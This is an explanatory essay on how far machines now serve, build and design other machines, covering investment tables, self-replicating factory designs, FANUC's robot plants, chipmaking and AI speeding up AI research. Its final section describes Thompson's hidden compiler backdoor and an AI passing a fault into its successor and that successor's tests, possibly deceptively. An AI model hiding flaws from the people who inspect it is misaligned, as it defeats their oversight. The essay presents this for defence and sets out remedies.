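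The most recent official American table is for 1997, so vom Lehn and Winberry (2020), in *The Investment Network, Sectoral Comovement, and the Changing U.S. Business Cycle*, made their own. They used records of how much each of 37 industries spent on 33 types of capital goods, and worked out which industries had produced each type. Their tables cover 1947 to 2018 and leave out farming and government.

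Construction, machinery, motor vehicles, and professional and technical services produced nearly 70% of all investment goods, but accounted for only about 15% of value added and a similar share of employment. This fits the service premise in so far as these industries work mainly for other producers. But construction supplies mostly buildings, and professional and technical services supply mostly intellectual property, such as software and research, so only machinery and motor vehicles make machines. The 70% figure also doesn't distinguish between uses of capital goods, so it includes a van bought by a hospital as well as a press bought by a factory.

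*On the Investment Network and Development* (Casal and Caunedo, 2024) estimates which industries supply capital goods to which others in 58 countries. It finds that industries supply themselves with intermediate goods to a greater extent than with capital goods. This suggests that capital goods do not mostly circulate among the industries that make them, but it is weak evidence about machine makers in particular, because the comparison covers every industry, including many that make little or no equipment.

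*Material and Carbon Footprints of Machinery Capital* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimated who uses new machinery worldwide. It weighted each machine by the greenhouse gases released in making it, and counted vehicles and furniture as machinery. In 2019, manufacturing and mining took about 40%, services 30%, utilities and transport 9% each, agriculture 7% and construction 6%. The 40% includes machine makers, but also mines, food factories and clothing factories. So by this measure, at least three fifths of the machinery went to industries that do not make machines.

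If producers' new machines amount to 4% of GDP, and manufacturers and mines buy 40% of them, those purchases come to about 1.6% of GDP. Machine makers' own share would be smaller still. This estimate is crude because the two studies define machinery differently, and one weights it by emissions rather than price. It also leaves out the steel, parts and electricity used to make machines. Still, it suggests that machines for making machines are a small part of what a modern economy produces, at least when measured in money.

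Machinery looks much larger in physical measures. Jiang and colleagues calculate that machinery production used 30% of the world's metal in 2019. They also find that in developed economies at least 80% of recent investment in machinery replaced machines going out of use, while in China about half of it added to the stock. Whether a replacement serves people depends on what the old machine did. A new oven that replaces an old one still bakes bread, so the 80% figure doesn't by itself show that the system works mostly to maintain itself, as a supporter of the service premise might think.

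The most detailed evidence comes from *The carbon footprint of machine tools and metal working machinery* (Hertwich and Jiang, 2025), which calls machinery "the capital good to make other capital goods". It examines six American product categories in 2012, including machine tools, industrial moulds and material-handling equipment. Buyers spent $86 billion on them, of which about $60 billion was investment and $25 billion was for items they soon used up. Measured by emissions, the largest user of the long-lasting equipment was the industry that makes light trucks and utility vehicles, followed by oil refineries, iron and steel, scientific research and car manufacturing. Some machine tools are therefore only one step from the consumer, such as those that help to make a family's car, while those that help to make steel are much further away.

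Hertwich and Jiang also found that this equipment contributed, on average, only 0.4% of a product's carbon footprint. Among the products that depended most on it, the share was 10% for relays and industrial controls, almost 5% for screws, bolts and similar turned parts, 4.5% for special tools and dies, and 3.4% for the machinery that makes semiconductors. Most of these products go into machines or help to make them. Modern statistics therefore show the circle of machines making parts for machines that began with Maudslay's screws, but within a narrow group of industries.

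General-purpose machinery appears in the data as an important input to general-purpose machinery, but Hertwich and Jiang suspect that this partly reflects firms selling half-finished parts to others in the same category. The tables record trade between firms, so a pump casing sold to the firm that finishes the pump can look like a machine used to make another machine. Global data don't resolve this, because the main databases divide all machinery into between three and eight groups. Liu, Jiang and Hertwich say in *Environmental Impact of Machinery and Equipment* that this is too coarse to show who uses which types.

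### Memory chips and phones

In 2026, manufacturers could not make enough memory chips for both AI data centres and phones. Phone makers had to compete with data centres for supplies, and phones became more expensive.

A memory chip in a data centre holds data for the processor beside it, so it directly serves a machine. Whether it also serves a person depends on what the processor is doing. If an AI system is answering somebody's question, the answer reaches that person within seconds. If the data centre is training a new model, the chip serves the model's future users, who may be fewer than the company hopes. The chip and its entry in the accounts would be the same in both cases.

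The companies that run data centres outbid phone makers because they expect customers or investors to pay for what AI does. The would-be buyer of a cheap phone still loses out, but this looks more like a conflict between two groups of people, one with more money behind it, than a machine taking a person's place. The case would support the service premise more strongly if data centres came to spend most of their capacity on work that no present or future customer had any use for.

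National accounts would barely show a shift from making goods for people to making goods for other machines. A company's servers count as investment and a household's phone as consumption, but both are final demand, the part of an input-output table where supply chains end. If a chipmaker moved half of its production from phone chips to server chips, the finished phones and servers would still count as final demand.

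### Web pages that machines read

On the web, machines are both suppliers and a large part of the audience. Imperva, which sells protection against unwanted bots and so has a commercial interest in the problem, estimated in its *2025 Bad Bot Report* that automated programs generated 51% of web traffic in 2024, with malicious bots accounting for 37% of all traffic. Traffic share is a poor measure of value, because a program can request thousands of pages in the time a person takes to read one. Most of these requests also have no price, so they do not appear as sales in an input–output table.

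Some of the traffic serves people fairly directly. A search engine's crawler copies a page so that somebody can find it later, and a monitoring program checks that a shop's website is working before customers arrive. Other bots serve one person by harming another, such as those that try stolen passwords on thousands of accounts. These bots don't benefit the public, but they still work for a human thief, so they don't support the service premise that machines work for other machines.

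Advertising fraud comes closer to what the premise describes. A fraudster sets up a website and sends bots to load its pages, an automated auction sells the advertising space, and another program delivers an advertisement that no person sees. Machines can handle every step between the advertiser's payment and the fraudster's income. The advertiser fails to reach people, but the fraudster gets the money, so the fraud counts as a success if the only test is whether the chain ends by satisfying a human want.

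## How far can machines build machines without people?

The production premise is that machines now do most of the work of making other machines, whoever uses them. The strongest evidence for it would be a set of machines that copied itself completely without human help. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out on paper how a machine could do this. Nobody has built one that starts from raw materials, but engineers have designed or built several systems that partly copy themselves. The work these systems leave to people is a good guide to how far the premise holds.

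### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, lists common arguments that machines cannot reproduce. According to one, a machine that copies itself would need a full description of itself, and because the description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. According to another, machines can make only things simpler than themselves: an assembly line can build a car, but no number of cars could build an assembly line.

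Von Neumann answered both arguments by imagining a machine that floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. The parts come in about a dozen kinds, such as rigid bars, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld or cut. The machine has three working units and a tape.

- The constructor reads a description of a machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
- The copier duplicates a description without carrying it out.
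- The controller switches the other two on in the right order, fits a tape to the new machine and cuts it loose.
- The tape holds a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

If M stands for the three units together and d(M) for the tape that describes them, one round of copying goes like this:

| Step | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | M + d(M) |
| The copier uses up the tape and makes three new ones | M + 3d(M) |
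| The constructor follows one tape, using it up, and builds a second M | 2M + 2d(M) |
| The controller leaves each M with one tape | Two complete machines, each M + d(M) |

In von Neumann's own outline the copier made only two tapes, which left the parent without one. Making three solves that.

The tape describes the three units but not itself, which avoids an endless series of descriptions. The new machine still gets a tape because the copier duplicates it mark by mark, without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use of the tape, as instructions and as something to copy, as the fundamental feature of the design. Living cells do something similar with DNA, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring. The argument isn't circular, because the constructor can build any machine from its description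 and the copier can copy any description. An engineer could therefore specify both before writing the tape that describes them.

Von Neumann countered the assembly-line argument by suggesting a threshold of complexity, below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which they can build machines at least as complex as themselves. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts but admitted that he had no good estimate. His constructor could build anything that could be made from the loose parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes the objection that self-copying requires far less, since the machine only has to be able to build itself.

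The design's weak point as a model of industry is that it assumes a supply of loose parts. With large enough parts, self-copying becomes trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. Von Neumann tried to choose parts of a sensible size, but he acknowledged that taking them for granted meant setting aside half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half. He also left out fuel, energy and repair. He later worked out a more exact version on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a single machine and its tape would have filled about 200,000 squares, and the first computer version, a simplified one, appeared only in 1995. His work shows that self-copying is logically possible, but not how a real factory would obtain parts such as bearings.

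### Closure, and why 95% may not be enough

Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure, a production system's ability to supply its own needs, into three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can obtain and shape all the materials it consists of, make every part and put the parts together. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do this. It has information closure if it can control the whole process. A system with all three would still take in ore and sunlight but would collect them itself.

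Percentages of closure are easy to misread. Suppose a factory makes robots with 200 parts each. It produces 190 of the parts and buys the other ten, which are four chips and six bearings, so its closure by count is 95%. If deliveries stop when the storeroom holds 1,000 chips and 600 bearings, the factory has enough chips for 250 robots but enough bearings for only 100, so it can build only 100 more. Learning to make its own chips would raise its closure to 97%, but it would still stop after 100 robots.

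The result also depends on the unit. If the ten bought parts weigh 3 kilograms and the whole robot weighs 300, closure by weight is 99%. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a similar measure that divides the weight of outside supplies by the weight of everything the system needs to copy itself. A fully independent system would score zero, but a factory that imported all its chips would also score close to zero, because chips weigh so little.

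Making a missing part can require machines that contain other parts the factory doesn't make. To make bearings, for example, it needs grinding machines, which have such parts. Suppose that the factory lacks ten kinds of part, and that the machinery for making them adds, on average, one new kind for every two on the list. The list then grows by 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and levels off at 20. If each missing kind added one or more new ones, the list would never end. Freitas and Gilbreath argue that for industry as a whole it must end, since existing machines already make all the machines there are. They could not say how small a self-sufficient set of machines might be.

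### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study at the University of Santa Clara examined, among other things, whether a factory on the Moon could build copies of itself from lunar soil. This would avoid the cost and danger of sending construction workers.

A 100-ton "seed" would land carrying robots, workshops and a chemical plant. Five paving robots would melt soil into basalt slabs for a floor, while other robots dug up soil to feed the factory. One section would separate out the chemical elements, another would cast parts and finish them with lasers, and a third would assemble them. A roof of solar cells would supply the power. After a year of unpacking, the seed would be 120 metres across and would make its own weight in components every year, giving it a replication time of one year.

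Those headline figures were assumptions. In a separate paper on the design, Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that 100 tons was very roughly the payload that four Apollo missions could have put on the Moon. It also fell between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tons for partly self-copying lunar factories and 433 tons for a self-copying space probe. The team chose the one-year replication time on similar grounds. It then added up estimates for the equipment and got between 63 and 146 tons, which made 100 plausible. Its power estimates varied more widely, from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

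Freitas and Gilbreath also give a closure figure of 90–96%, but it comes from earlier studies of space factories meant to make other goods rather than copies of themselves. They call the missing 4–10% "vitamin parts", which might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, all light enough to send from Earth.

Freitas and Zachary did make a calculation of their own, for chemical elements. They asked how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery it built. For a single element, the answer is

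R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which they took to be 93%. If an element makes up 1% of the machinery and 0.1% of the soil, then R is 0.01 divided by 0.00093, or about 11. The element that is hardest to get in sufficient quantity sets the figure for the whole factory.

They found that processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery would supply more than 90% of the materials the factory needed. Supplying all of them would take 45 kilograms if the designers used only 18 elements, and 2,984 if they used the 84 elements in their estimate for American industry. They concluded that importing the last 5–10% might well be cheaper. Even a factory that supplied all its own elements would be well short of independence, because it could have every element in a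 computer chip and still be unable to make one.

The team planned for robots to do the repairs and a central computer to run the factory, but it also considered having operators on Earth run the machines by remote control. Freitas and Zachary add that people might live in the factory and help it reproduce, since an economy that includes both people and machines can also copy itself. In every version, people could reprogram the factory from Earth to change its products or improve the next copy. So people would have kept overall control even of a factory that made all of its own parts.

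### A printer that prints its own brackets

RepRap is a much cheaper attempt, and people have built it. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started it in 2005 as an open project to design a 3D printer that could print as many of its own parts as possible. The printer melts plastic and lays it down in layers. By 2008 one machine had printed the plastic parts for a second, which worked and could print parts itself.

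The early RepRap machines could print about half of their own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners, which users had to buy. The printed parts were mostly plastic brackets, holders and similar pieces. Users also bought the motors, circuit boards, steel rods and heated nozzle, then assembled and adjusted the machine, supplied it with plastic and repaired it. The designs came from Bowyer's group and from volunteers who shared improvements online. RepRap therefore had partial closure in parts and almost none in energy, assembly or information. It did not need more closure to spread, because its designers relied on industry for parts that hobbyists could easily buy.

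Printing in more materials would help with some of the missing parts. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* hypothesizes that a printer able to handle plastic, metal, glass and ceramic could serve as a general constructor like von Neumann's, working from lunar soil.

### Robots that build robots

Industrial robots have helped build other industrial robots for more than forty years. In the mid-1970s a study for Japan's trade ministry forecast a factory where ten people would do the work of about 750, and which would be capable of "self-reproduction". Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and of control systems for machine tools, announced a plant where robots would make robots "virtually without human intervention". The company planned to employ 100 supervisory staff in the first year and 200 after five years, less than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary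 machine factory would need for the same output.

FANUC's plants now come closer to that description. FANUC (2026) describes automated assembly systems in which large numbers of its robots put together new ones. Conveying equipment takes the finished robots to an area where they are tested automatically before shipment. The company had shipped a million robots by 2023, according to FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025), and its robot sales in the year to March 2025 were 330 billion yen.

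FANUC's factory for motor parts contains a modern version of Maudslay's circle. Robots load lathes, the lathes cut shafts for motors, and motors of this kind move the robots. Since June 2024, a single new building has housed this work and automated the supply of materials, machining, cleaning, inspection and shipping. Even the jaws that grip the workpiece, which machinists once changed by hand, are now changed automatically. But the circle is incomplete, because FANUC sells other machine tools but not lathes.

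Industrial Automation India's *FANUC* (2026), a trade article, reports that FANUC's production lines can run for up to 30 days with nobody there, and that lighting, heating and walkways for people are largely unnecessary. The company's own history gives a similar figure, but only for robot cells, meaning robots grouped with the machine tools they serve. The cells it introduced in 2002 could run unattended for 720 hours, or 30 days. Its 2026 account of unattended work also concerns machining, which it says can continue for long hours, including nights and weekends. FANUC also designed the new motor-parts building with workers in mind, and improved its ventilation to make the air safe for them. The 30-day figure is therefore good evidence that machining can run unattended, but weaker evidence that a whole factory can.

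Assembly is less uniformly automated. FANUC mentions no assembly workers in its account of its robot line, though it does not claim there are none. In the plants for its other machines, people still fit heavy units and spindles alongside collaborative robots, which are designed to work safely near people.

The company employs many more people away from the production line. More than 30% of its employees are engineers, and it spent 46.7 billion yen on research and development in the year to March 2025, more than the 40.1 billion it invested in buildings and equipment. Its buyers get parts from several suppliers so one failure does not stop production. More than 2,300 service and support staff around the world answer calls, visit customers and manage spare parts. By the end of 2024, FANUC had repaired over 2.1 million items and had more than three million spare parts in stock. Customers must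 also install, program and maintain the robots. The company runs an academy to teach them how, and its president calls the shortage of engineers who can automate a factory a serious problem.

Between 2016 and 2025 FANUC's workforce grew by 60%, from 6,327 to 10,113, while its sales rose by 28%. Its production lines did not necessarily become less automated, since the total includes designers, salespeople and repairers in many countries. But those people belong in any test of the production premise, because the robots would not exist or keep working without them. New plants also depend on people. Leonida (2026), in *Robotics Growth Drives FANUC's Major Michigan Investment*, reports that the company will spend $90 million on another American site for making robots and automation equipment, and that its American expansion has created more than 700 jobs since 2019.

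Humanoid robots might take over some of the work that fixed robots leave to people. A machine with two hands and legs could, in principle, fit parts and carry out repairs in buildings designed for human workers. In March 2025, the Californian company Figure announced a plant called BotQ, whose first line would be able to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and said its humanoids would help build others. That number was a planned capacity, and Figure has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

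The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, was more cautious in 2026. It said the abilities of humanoids in real production were limited to demonstrations and pilot projects, and it did not expect factories to adopt them widely as general helpers in the near or medium term. A conventional robot has only the joints its task requires, so it is easier to control, faster and more reliable than a humanoid. In its review of trends for the year, the federation added that humanoids would have to match conventional machines on speed, energy use and maintenance costs, and match people on dexterity. Until they do, people will still do most of the awkward fitting and repair.

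### What it takes to make a chip

Every modern robot needs chips, and the plants that make them complicate both sides of the argument. People handle the product less in these plants than in almost any other factory. A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the material underneath and add new films. They repeat such steps hundreds of times over a couple of months or more. In an advanced plant, vehicles on overhead rails carry the wafers between machines in sealed boxes.

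Projecting the pattern is called lithography, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML developed the machines that chipmakers use for this. Inside each one, a laser strikes droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off the light. Air and glass would absorb this light, so it travels through a vacuum and bounces off mirrors that must be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre.

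ASML buys the laser from Trumpf and the mirrors from Zeiss, both German companies. Zeiss needs polishing equipment, instruments that can detect errors smaller than an atom, and people who know how to use both. The complete machine has about 100,000 parts. ASML's staff test it, take it apart and ship it, and engineers then spend months reassembling and adjusting it at the customer's plant. Specialists stay available afterwards, because an hour's stoppage is expensive.

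Besides this machine, the chip plant needs wafers and light-sensitive coatings, for which Japanese companies are leading suppliers, as well as very pure water and gases and steady electricity. Technicians maintain hundreds of other machines. Process engineers look for the causes of defects and change the settings, and buyers arrange supplies years ahead. Other engineers design the chips, increasingly with the help of AI.

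Chipmaking is circular too, because lithography machines contain chips. The first machines of a new generation run on chips from older plants, then make the chips that their successors will use, much as a soft temporary screw in Maudslay's workshop helped to make a better one. But this process involves thousands of firms in several countries. In the robot factory example, four of the 200 parts were chips that the factory could not make. To make them, it would have to add most of this network.

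### Where the circle closes

How much closure exists depends on where one draws the boundary.

| Boundary | Matter | Energy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot factory | Assembles and tests robots from parts that mostly come from elsewhere | Depends on outside power | Engineers supply designs and programs |
| A firm such as FANUC | Makes its own motors, controls and robots, and some machine tools; buys chips and other parts | Buys electricity and generates some from solar panels | Employees design, plan and buy |
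| The world economy | Makes every part of every machine in use | Produces all the energy it uses | People still direct much of the work, with growing help from software |

Countries fall somewhere between the last two rows, and their position can change quickly. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese firms supplied 30% of the industrial robots installed in China in 2020 and 57% in 2024. These robots may still contain foreign parts, so the figures don't measure how much of each robot China can make. No country makes everything that an advanced chip plant needs.

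Only the world economy has complete closure, and it includes billions of people. Widening a system's boundary to include more of the machines that industry needs also brings in the miners, lens polishers, buyers and repairers who work with them. A robot cell that runs unattended for a month is a small part of the world economy, and the rest of the economy supplies its materials, tools and programs beforehand.

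The production premise is therefore true of some stages of manufacture, but it is currently false of the whole process from ore to working machine. In the most automated plants, machines do nearly all the cutting, moulding and carrying, and on some lines they also do most of the assembly. But output would soon fall if people stayed away. Human work may be a small share of the operations on a robot line, but production can still depend on it. Bearings were a small share of the parts used in the factory that made 95% of its own parts, and production stopped when they ran out.

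## Do machines now design their successors?

A robot line that runs unattended for a month still makes only what engineers have designed. Software has done part of the design work since the 1960s, mostly for other software and for the chips that run it. AI systems now help to build the AI systems that will replace them. Whether this amounts to machines designing their successors depends on which design decisions people still make.

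### Compilers and chip layouts

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can carry out. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the programming language Lisp in Lisp itself. They ran it inside an interpreter, a slower program that carries out Lisp code directly, and had it translate its own code. After that it could run without the interpreter. Many later compilers also compile themselves.

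GCC, a widely used free compiler, normally builds a new version of itself in three stages. An existing compiler translates the new source code to make a first copy. The first copy translates the same source code to make a second, and the second does the same to make a third. The second and third copies should be identical because the new compiler translated the same code to make both, so any difference reveals a fault. If programmers have made GCC produce faster code, the second copy runs faster than the first.

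People write a compiler's source code, including its rules for improving programs. The compiler then chooses the instructions, their order, and which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory, and nobody reviews those choices one by one. Compiling GCC a thousand more times would not improve it unless somebody changed the source code, so a compiler that compiles itself is much closer to copying itself than to designing a successor.

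Engineers using chip-design software describe what a chip must do and set limits on its area, speed and power use. One program turns the description into a network of logic gates, and another places the gates on the silicon and routes the wires between them. An advanced chip has billions of transistors, too many for any team to lay out by hand. The software chooses nearly every position, following instructions from people to reduce measures such as wire length and signal delay. In 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning system could place a chip's large blocks in under six hours. Google used it for its own AI chips, though other researchers disputed how far it improved on existing software.

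In 2025 Google DeepMind applied a similar approach to program code. Its AlphaEvolve system has a language model propose changes to a program, then runs and scores each new version and builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened overall training by 1%. The system ran on Gemini models, so this was a small case of AI improving the process that makes its successors. People chose the problem and how to score answers, much as Arthur and Polak chose the list of needs for their evolving circuits.

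Even without AI's help, engineers design a language model less directly than Maudslay designed a lathe. They choose the model's structure, the data and the target. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which a training program adjusts until the model scores well.

### Three feedback loops

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides this process into three feedback loops, each with its own delay.

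| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve training methods, data and other code | About three months to train a new leading model |
| Chip technology | Do the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make enough chips |
| Chip production | Use robots to mine materials, and to build and run chip factories | Years to build a factory |

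Developers can adjust a trained model in much less than three months, and a factory can start on a new chip design within weeks. But making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year, according to a rough estimate based on Nvidia's sales growth.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research would come later because it relies more on physical experiments and on specialists who teach one another. Chip production would come last, since robots would have to replace the technicians, lens polishers and repairers the industry still depends on.

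Whether a loop speeds up depends on how much improvement each round of research brings. Suppose AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, and software twice as good lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of research produces 1.2 doublings of software quality, which makes the software 2.3 times as good. The next doubling of research requires twice as much work, but there are 2.3 times as many researchers to do it, so it takes about 13% less time. The estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 doublings. At 0.4, there would be only 1.3 times as many researchers, and the next doubling would take about 50% longer.

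Since that range extends well below and well above 1, they estimate about a 50% chance that software research alone would accelerate. They raise it to 75% with chip technology included and 90% with all three loops. These estimates assume that AI has already taken over the work and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

Forty years of data support the higher figure for chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. Investment therefore doubled about four times and computing power about twenty times, or roughly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower return in future, partly because chips are approaching physical limits.

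### What the companies' records show

Specialists disagree about how new this is. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automating AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues write that some observers see companies' growing use of AI as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. By late 2026, people inside two leading companies had also given assessments.

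One is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

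The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the earlier Anthropic scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

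Faster progress could have causes other than AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Outsiders cannot properly check how much AI contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

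By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Both findings can be true because they concern different companies, and the same tools can speed up one company much more than another. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, and running experiments and deciding what to try next take the rest. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 82% as long as before. If coding had taken half the time, the project would take 55% as long, nearly doubling the pace. AlphaEvolve's gains shrank from 23% to 1% for the same reason.

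The amount of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research. In July 2026 the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, giving a personal view that some colleagues disputed, suggested several reasons why a large increase in code at Anthropic might mean less than it seemed to. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same job, and much of the extra code may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Research also needs computing power, and Kwa guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before research and development as a whole went twice as fast.

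The conflict within Google is harder to resolve. On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Practice may have changed since the October report, and an interview remark is weaker evidence than a detailed assessment, particularly from someone with a product to promote. But AI could be contributing a lot even without a significant speed-up. Davidson and colleagues point out that each advance in AI has so far needed exponentially more computing, data and human effort. If AI now supplies some of that extra effort, it could be a major factor in maintaining the old pace.

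### Who does which part of the work

Developing a model involves writing code, choosing experiments, setting goals and approving the release. People can do any of these in fact or only in name. They decide in fact when they have independent grounds for a decision and sometimes refuse, rather than signing whatever they are given.

AI does much of the work of proposing changes. Google reports that people remain involved, but that could mean anything from rethinking a design to typing one sentence of instructions. A smaller case shows their role more clearly. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* how they left the model to work unattended for 11 hours on Google's software for building AI agents, which has nearly 17,000 automated tests. They accepted two of its changes, one of which cut the time needed to prepare long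 sessions by about 40%, and rejected four. The article is promotional, and a busier team might check less, but here people decided which changes to keep.

Choosing experiments takes a different kind of judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026 on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same separate coding agent carried out every experiment, so the models' coding skill did not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. They measured how much computing each researcher, human or model, used over successive experiments to reach a given score.

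By this measure, a model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing has twice the expert's skill. The human baseline may be lower than the best people could do, because there were only a few experts per problem. Still, choosing better experiments is like adding computing, so companies have a strong reason to let AI choose them wherever it does so more efficiently. AlphaEvolve already picks its own trials on problems that people have set. If people approve experiments that they could not have chosen as well themselves, their approval might soon become a formality.

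TasteVal does not test the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn also count as part of research taste. Anthropic's TASTE test comes closer. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by an earlier Claude model, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the official answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model Anthropic tested, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The official answers are themselves shaky, because the researchers' first ratings agreed little more than chance would predict and became more consistent only after the researchers discussed them.

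People still set the main goals. Managers decide which models to build, what they are for and how much to spend on them. But some smaller choices are moving to AI. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models. Allocating computing also influences which ideas get tested.

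Humans are formally responsible for approving releases at all these companies. Managers can refuse a release, but they may lack good evidence for deciding. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risks from automated research were acceptable, based partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

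Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR could publish its disagreement, but it had no power to stop a release.

### When AI writes both the product and the tests

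People who approve AI-written programs usually rely on tests, which AI increasingly writes too. Suppose a billing program must charge customers for each day of the month, but the model writes it to count 30 days in every month. If the same model writes the tests, they may contain the same error, and the program would pass them despite charging the wrong amount in longer or shorter months.

More alarmingly, a compiler can pass on a flaw that no one reading the source code could find. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in a 1984 lecture. An attacker alters a compiler so that it inserts a secret password whenever it translates the login program. A second change makes it insert both changes whenever it translates a compiler. The attacker then builds this compiler and deletes both changes from its source code, but every compiler built with the altered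 one still inherits them.

An AI system that helped to write its successor and the software for inspecting that successor could pass on a fault in a similar way, with or without any intention to deceive. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, have signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that warns more broadly that capabilities could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

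Thompson's attack also has a remedy, which doesn't require reading the compiled instructions. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then using the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the final copy matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect contains nothing that its source code does not, unless the second compiler carries the same hidden flaw. Tests written by people or by an unrelated AI system offer similar but weaker protection against shared mistakes.

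A machine-checked proof gives more assurance than an ordinary test because it covers all of a program's possible inputs, not just some of them. A small checking program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. People need to trust the checker and understand the statement it has checked, but they do not have to follow the proof. AI can therefore raise assurance by writing proofs that would be too long and tedious for people to write.

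There is good evidence that such proofs work. The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to a range of compilers, including CompCert, and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every other compiler sometimes produced wrong code without warning. They found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but about six years of processor time revealed none in the part that it did.

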